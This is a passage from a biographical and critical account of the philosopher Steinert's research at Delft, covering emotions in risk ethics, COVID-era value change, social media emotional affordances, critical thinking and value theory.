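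His other objections were more practical. The book recommends cultivating emotions, and Steinert asked whether and how people could do this. He had argued in his thesis that being amused is not a skill to practise, but here he was more hopeful. He reasoned that birdwatchers and wine connoisseurs learn to perceive more than others, so people might also learn to be more emotionally sensitive. He suggested night schools, lessons in ordinary schools and virtual reality, citing a Stanford study in which participants experienced a simulation of becoming homeless. Roeser did not comment on virtual reality, but she agreed that education should include the emotions. She wanted every subject to do this, including engineering and economics, and compared the approach to Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit.

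Steinert also doubted that emotions such as empathy always do good, because empathy can motivate cruelty and collective anger has often fuelled hatred. He therefore thought that emotions help democracy only within suitable institutions and procedures, and he complained that Roeser's advice on emotional deliberation was mostly about single meetings. She called this "an excellent question" and pointed to the parts of her book on reflection, political deliberation and art, but she named no suitable institution apart from education.

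In his last objection, Steinert doubted that art makes people more compassionate, and he had found no study showing that it does. The objection also counts against the article he had written with Roeser a year earlier, which claimed that artworks can broaden people's perspectives through empathy and compassion. Roeser agreed that art can mislead and manipulate, and that people need a setting where they can examine both the work and their reactions to it, but she cited no evidence that art makes people more compassionate.

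### The 2023 chapter

In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, Roeser and Steinert (2023) address part of Steinert's question by discussing who would have to take emotions seriously, namely universities, companies, policy makers and the public. They suggest that engineering schools could teach students to reflect on emotions as well as on ethical arguments. Governments could include emotions in citizen panels, or let people try out different energy mixes on an interactive dashboard and see whom each would affect. Roeser and Steinert also suggest redesigning social media to encourage deliberation, a subject they discuss with Lavinia Marin in a later paper.

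Roeser and Steinert's most concrete example is an engineer who feels uncomfortable about a design choice that saves money but makes the product less safe. A company that let her say so might learn of the problem in time. But an employee who fears for her job may keep quiet even if her manager invites her to speak. They recognise that companies can use ethics for show and that ethicists who work with them attract suspicion. They suggest that regulators could make ethics reviews compulsory for some companies.

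The chapter also goes further than the 2020 article on conflicts between values. Designers can weigh costs against benefits, set a minimum for each value or look for a design that serves all of them. Roeser and Steinert argue that emotions can improve these methods by showing which values matter most to people, drawing attention to neglected ones and helping opponents understand each other. People can also examine whether an emotion reflects their values. Here the chapter cites a 2021 study by Contzen and others in the Groningen team to support the point that the way authorities introduce a technology affects emotions about it. Anger at the council might therefore make the woman think worse of the filling station itself, and discussion could help her separate her feelings about each.

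Using emotions to rank values is riskier than Roeser and Steinert suggest. The woman's fear may be strong because she cares deeply about safety, or because she has false information or overestimates how bad living near the station will be. Roeser and Steinert acknowledge that emotions can rest on misunderstandings and biases, but they mention errors in predicting emotions only briefly, in the conclusion. There they also write of "appropriate" and "inappropriate" emotions without repeating their earlier distinction between appropriateness and fittingness. The distinction would have been useful here, because a designer deciding how much weight to give the woman's fear has to ask whether the station is dangerous, not whether other people approve of her being afraid.

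## Value change, social media and the assistant professorship at Delft

By October 2020 Steinert was a postdoc on ValueChange, Ibo van de Poel's project at Delft, funded by the European Research Council. Engineers and ethicists had already developed ways to build values into a design, but according to *Design for changing values*, the European Commission's account of the project on CORDIS, they had overlooked the possibility that values change after the design is finished. Many of today's energy and transport systems, for example, date from a time when sustainability was not a central value, and engineers now struggle to fit it in. The team wanted to explain how values change and to build computer models that would help designers prepare for it. It also studied cases such as French nuclear power and household robots.

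CORDIS lists Steinert's 2019 articles among ValueChange's publications, so he may have worked on that project and the responsible innovation project at the same time for a while. He was already an assistant professor according to the author note in his 2023 book, and 4TU.Ethics and Technology still listed him in that post in June 2026.

### From fearful posts to new values

In July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, Steinert (2020), in *Corona and value change. The role of social media and emotional contagion*, argued that emotional posts about the virus could change what a whole society values. The argument is a chain:

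1. In a crisis, people post mostly negative emotions on social media.
2. Other users catch these emotions.
3. Fear and anger come to prevail in the society for a long time, which Steinert calls a negative emotional climate.
4. People then care more about security and less about freedom and tolerance.
5. They become readier to accept policies and technologies that restrict civil liberties.

There is good evidence for the first and last steps of Steinert's argument, but little for the steps between them. Researchers had often found negative emotions online after disasters. Anger and fear were common in tweets during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and one early study of the pandemic found that almost half of the tweets about the virus in late January 2020 expressed fear. Another study, of more than 60,000 Twitter users after the 2015 attacks in Paris, found sadness and anger but also a long-term increase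 in expressions of solidarity. Steinert mentions the solidarity only in brackets, though it is a difficulty for his argument, because solidarity is close to the concern for others that a threat is supposed to weaken.

In emotional contagion, people's emotions become more like those of the people around them, usually without their noticing. This can also happen online. Steinert cites an experiment, published in 2014, in which researchers changed the emotional content of Facebook users' news feeds to see whether emotions would spread. Platforms also have a commercial reason to promote emotional posts, because they hold people's attention, which sells advertising. But Steinert's argument depends on fear spreading, and the studies he cites on which emotions spread best are about other emotions. On the Chinese platform Weibo, angry posts spread more than joyful or sad ones, and Twitter users were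 more likely to pass on messages about cancer that contained joy or anger. He also concedes that people usually share positive emotions more often than negative ones, with anger as the apparent exception.

Steinert takes the idea of an emotional climate from Joseph de Rivera. A climate lasts longer than the emotional atmosphere a political speech may create, and it depends on conditions that affect many people, such as poverty or repression. Chile, for example, moved from a climate of fear to one of hope at the end of its military dictatorship. Steinert suggests that contagion, together with norms about emotion, could produce a climate. Someone who sees fearful posts every evening may come to think that everybody is afraid and that she ought to be too. If she then posts something fearful herself, she strengthens the norm.

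This step is conjecture. Researchers had shown that platforms have their own norms about which emotions to express, but Steinert cites no case in which online contagion produced a lasting emotional climate. Such a case would also be hard to identify during a pandemic, because widespread disease can itself create an emotional climate, and people had reason to be afraid in 2020 whether or not they used social media.

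Steinert relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz for his account of the shift in values. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values by the goals behind them. Some of these goals conflict, so when security becomes more important to people, values with opposite goals should become less important, including universalism (concern for the welfare of people in general). Conformity and tradition are compatible with security and should become more important with it. After the global financial crisis, young Europeans did move from values such as hedonism towards security and tradition.

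Such studies show that values can change after a threat, but not that emotions caused the change, let alone emotions that people caught online. Steinert fills this gap with Barbara Fredrickson's theory that positive emotions broaden attention and negative ones narrow it to the threat and ways to escape it. People in a fearful society would then keep noticing dangers, and might come to rank security higher. This is plausible, but the new ranking is supposed to last, and people's attention may widen again once they calm down.

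Steinert's claims about the political consequences are easier to support. People who value universalism tend to favour equality and social welfare, while those who value security favour order. Some evidence from the United States after 11 September 2001 suggests that threatened people will give up civil liberties for safety. Steinert worried that frightened people would accept contact-tracing apps without considering their privacy, and that technology companies would profit from this and from the extra time people spent online. He also feared moral regress. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell had called a morality that includes outsiders a "luxury good", because it depends on security and prosperity. Steinert therefore wanted public debate before governments introduced risky technologies, and recommended some "social media distancing".

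He discussed the paper with John Danaher on the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast that October. According to the show notes for the episode, *Social Media, COVID-19 and Value Change*, they covered what values and emotions are, whether the virus was promoting a negative climate, and how this might affect politics.

### Did values change?

Two years later, members of Steinert's project tested the prediction on news articles. In *COVID-19 and Changing Values*, van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro (2022) traced how often articles from six countries addressed eleven values. They used topic modelling, which identifies a value by a pattern of words rather than only by its name. In Reuters world news, the share of articles that addressed health and safety rose from under 10% to over 50% in about three months at the start of 2020. The shares for democracy, privacy and equality fell well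 below their usual range.

Steinert had predicted roughly this shift, but it did not last. In articles about the pandemic, the share for health and safety fell from at least 60% in January and February to about 40% between April and June, while most other values became more frequent. The shift was already fading when Steinert's paper came out. Van de Poel and colleagues concluded that he was right about the beginning of the pandemic and that the long-term effects on values might well be limited.

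Even the first part of that verdict is generous because, as Van de Poel and colleagues warn, how often a value appears in the news is not the same as how important it is. "Deaths" was one of the words they used to define health and safety, and journalists could hardly write about a deadly virus without it. More articles about privacy might mean that people valued it more, or only that tracing apps had put it at risk. The team also did not study emotions or social media, so their results cannot show whether emotional contagion contributed to the shift.

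The results give Schwartz's theory some support. Once attention to health and safety declined, seven of the ten values that the team could compare with the theory moved in the expected direction. The exceptions were economic welfare, conformity and belonging, which rose. The theory places all three with security or close to it, so they should have declined.

Surveys are a better test because respondents state what they value. Van de Poel and colleagues mention two. Reeskens and others found that values remained largely stable, while Lampert and others found that support for law and order had fallen across 24 countries and that people cared more about free choice. Lampert's first interviews took place between 23 January and 11 March 2020, which may have been too late to capture values before the pandemic. The survey could therefore have missed an early rise in concern for security, but such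 a rise would not have lasted.

These findings fit an older view that people's values fluctuate around stable points, and that societies change their values mainly as one generation replaces another. *Values in Crisis*, a text from the World Association for Public Opinion Research on a survey project, describes this view. The findings suggest that no lasting shift happened this time, but they do not refute Steinert, who claimed only that one could happen.

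### Emotional affordances

The corona paper barely discusses which features of a platform make emotions spread. Steinert took up this question with Matthew Dennis, a philosopher at Eindhoven, in *Emotions and Digital Well-Being* (Steinert and Dennis 2022). They start from the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which means what an environment offers to a creature with certain needs and abilities. A cave affords shelter, and a door knob affords grasping. The emotional affordances of social media are the properties "likely to induce an emotional state or emotion-related behavior". These affordances depend on the user as well as the platform. For instance, a disabled person who posts about her life may face abuse that others would not.

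Steinert and Dennis describe four affordances:

- **Expressing.** Facebook's reaction buttons, which it introduced in 2016, let users show love or anger with a click. Buttons and short posts suit simple emotions better than complex ones such as remorse.
- **Sharing.** Prominent buttons make it easy to pass on an emotional post, and so help contagion.
- **Consuming.** Notifications draw people back to the platform when they are doing something else.
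- **Evaluating.** Users constantly rate one another's posts. In a study that scanned teenagers' brains, seeing many likes activated the same circuits as eating chocolate.

Steinert and Dennis advise designing social media platforms for flourishing instead of pleasure. On a hedonic view of well-being, a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain, so negative emotions are simply bad. They think most platforms follow this view. On the eudaimonic view, which goes back to Aristotle, a good life consists in pursuing worthwhile goals, and negative emotions can help with that. Guilt may lead someone to behave better, and dissatisfaction may prompt her to ask what is wrong with her life.

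That explains likes better than outrage, which is often unpleasant. Steinert and Dennis themselves say that platforms make outrage very easy to express. It seems more likely that companies design for attention, whether it comes from pleasure or anger. If so, better theories of well-being will not persuade them to change. Steinert and Dennis suggest that designing for flourishing would help platforms keep their users, but they offer no evidence for this. They also do not describe a redesigned feature, so a designer who accepted their advice would still have to work out what to build.

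If negative emotions can be good for people, designers also need to know which ones to discourage. Steinert and Dennis object to the envy people feel when they see other users' glamorous holidays, because it paralyses them and does not help them pursue what they value. They could have added that such envy is often unfitting, since the photographs may show a life nobody leads.

### Thinking critically online

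Steinert, Roeser and Lavinia Marin, another Delft philosopher, disputed the common view that emotions are to blame for the lack of critical thinking on social media. Their article appeared online in 2022 and in an issue of the journal *Inquiry* in 2025. Steinert comes first on the title page, but PhilPeople's *Delft University of Technology* lists the authors in reverse order.

In *Feeling and thinking on social media*, Steinert, Marin and Roeser (2022) define critical thinking as the practice of trying to bring one's beliefs into line with the evidence while remaining open to revising one's values. This can be painful. A man who considers himself a pacifist but notices his own belligerent thoughts may begin to doubt what kind of person he is. A critical thinker examines this "sting" rather than dismissing the thought.

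Steinert and colleagues' main argument for the importance of emotions is that critical thinking involves practical reasoning, and emotions are central to practical reasoning because they draw attention to what matters in a situation. They conclude that emotions are central to critical thinking, but leave it to empirical researchers to find out whether people could think critically without them.

The more original part of the article is about students' surroundings. Students who do well in critical thinking classes can still fail to think critically elsewhere. Others have looked for the cause in the students, but Steinert and colleagues look at the settings in which students have to think. They use the term "affective scaffolding" for features of the environment that evoke, support or regulate emotions. A wedding ring can deepen a person's feelings for her spouse, and a friendly classroom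 can make students comfortable enough to admit a mistake.

Social media often has the opposite effect. Steinert and colleagues describe parts of it as "affective bubbles", where users gain approval for hostility towards opponents but not for empathy. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, for example, regard those who disagree as enemies and distrust journalists and scientists, so they dismiss contrary evidence in advance. Unlike a teacher, who can change the mood of a classroom, users have little control over a platform, so Steinert and colleagues call for platforms that encourage people to deliberate with sympathy and to change their minds.

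It is harder to say which emotions such a platform should discourage. The article associates anger with closed minds, but two years earlier Steinert and Roeser had cited defences of women's rage as a challenge to unjust norms. A platform that suppressed anger would also suppress some justified complaints, so it matters more whether angry users still listen to one another. The dispute with more rationalist researchers is also smaller in practice than in theory. Steinert and colleagues criticise psychologists who equate critical thinking with slow, analytic thought and who test whether prompts help people recognise fake news. But one of their own examples of scaffolding is a similar prompt, a regular phone reminder to question one's beliefs.

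In *Twisted thinking*, Marin and Steinert ask whether critical thinking can also help the public decide which values technology should serve. Technology may conflict with people's values through neglect, as when Ford sold the Pinto with a design that compromised passengers' safety. It may also do so through ignorance, and their example is AI that makes biased decisions about parole, jobs and loans. The usual remedy is to design for the values people hold, but they may never have examined those values.

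Marin and Steinert think that ordinary critical thinking is little help with this, because it takes values as its starting point. In their example, a campaigner for sustainability discovers that she wastes water at home. Critical thinking shows her that she is inconsistent, but not whether sustainability deserves her support. The "strong" critical thinking they discuss, which comes from the philosopher Richard Paul, does allow her to reconsider the value when she notices the inconsistency, so he is closer to them than they suggest. But if she lived consistently, his method would give her no reason to question the value. Marin and Steinert propose a "value-centred" critical thinking that would make her question it anyway. Someone who began to rank security above privacy in March 2020 could have used it to consider whether she would still do so when she was less afraid.

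### What is a value?

The disagreement over the pandemic arose partly because researchers meant different things by "value". Van de Poel and colleagues explain that psychologists usually treat values as part of an individual's personality, whereas a more sociological approach treats them as expectations that people in a society share. A person who is not generous by nature may still give generously because others expect it. Philosophers are more interested in what is really good, regardless of what people want. Surveys of personal values and counts of social values in the news can therefore give different results without either being wrong, and neither can show whether security ought to come first.

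In *Interdisciplinary Value Theory*, Steinert (2023) compares how psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers understand values and value change. The chapter *Psychology and Value* covers how psychologists distinguish values from attitudes and traits. *Anthropology and Value* covers the cultural processes by which people create values and pass them on, including Louis Dumont's account of values as parts of a hierarchical system of meaning. In *Philosophy and Value*, Steinert introduces distinctions that also matter to the other disciplines, such as those between things valuable in themselves and things valuable only for the sake of something else, and between subjective and objective views of value.

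He concludes that closer interaction between the disciplines will lead to better value theory, a modest claim for an introductory book. But if the disciplines are studying different things under one name, they may need to separate their theories before they can combine them.

### Disruptive technologies and AI

Steinert also takes part in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme that runs from 2020 to 2029. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the programme's central idea is that technologies such as AI and synthetic biology change society and also challenge the concepts people use to judge that change, such as autonomy, responsibility and naturalness. Challenging these concepts goes further than changing how people rank their values. Steinert had already written about how brain–computer interfaces challenge the legal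 concept of an act.

Steinert is one of many participants in ESDiT, and his best-known subjects at Delft come more from his work in ValueChange. The funding note to the social media article, for instance, credits ESDiT for Marin's and Roeser's contributions but ValueChange for his. ValueChange's publications also include "Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs" (2022), which he wrote with eight others on the structure of moral revolutions that involve technology.

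Steinert returned to the ethics of robots, the subject of "The Five Robots", in "The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots" (2023), written with Tom Coggins. In 2025 he and Marin published "CTRL+ Ethics", a chapter on teaching professional ethics that discusses large language models and moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. Neither the project's publication list nor PhilPeople's page for the department has a title by him on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Twisted thinking*, he and Marin discuss a more immediate danger, that automated decisions will reproduce existing inequalities.
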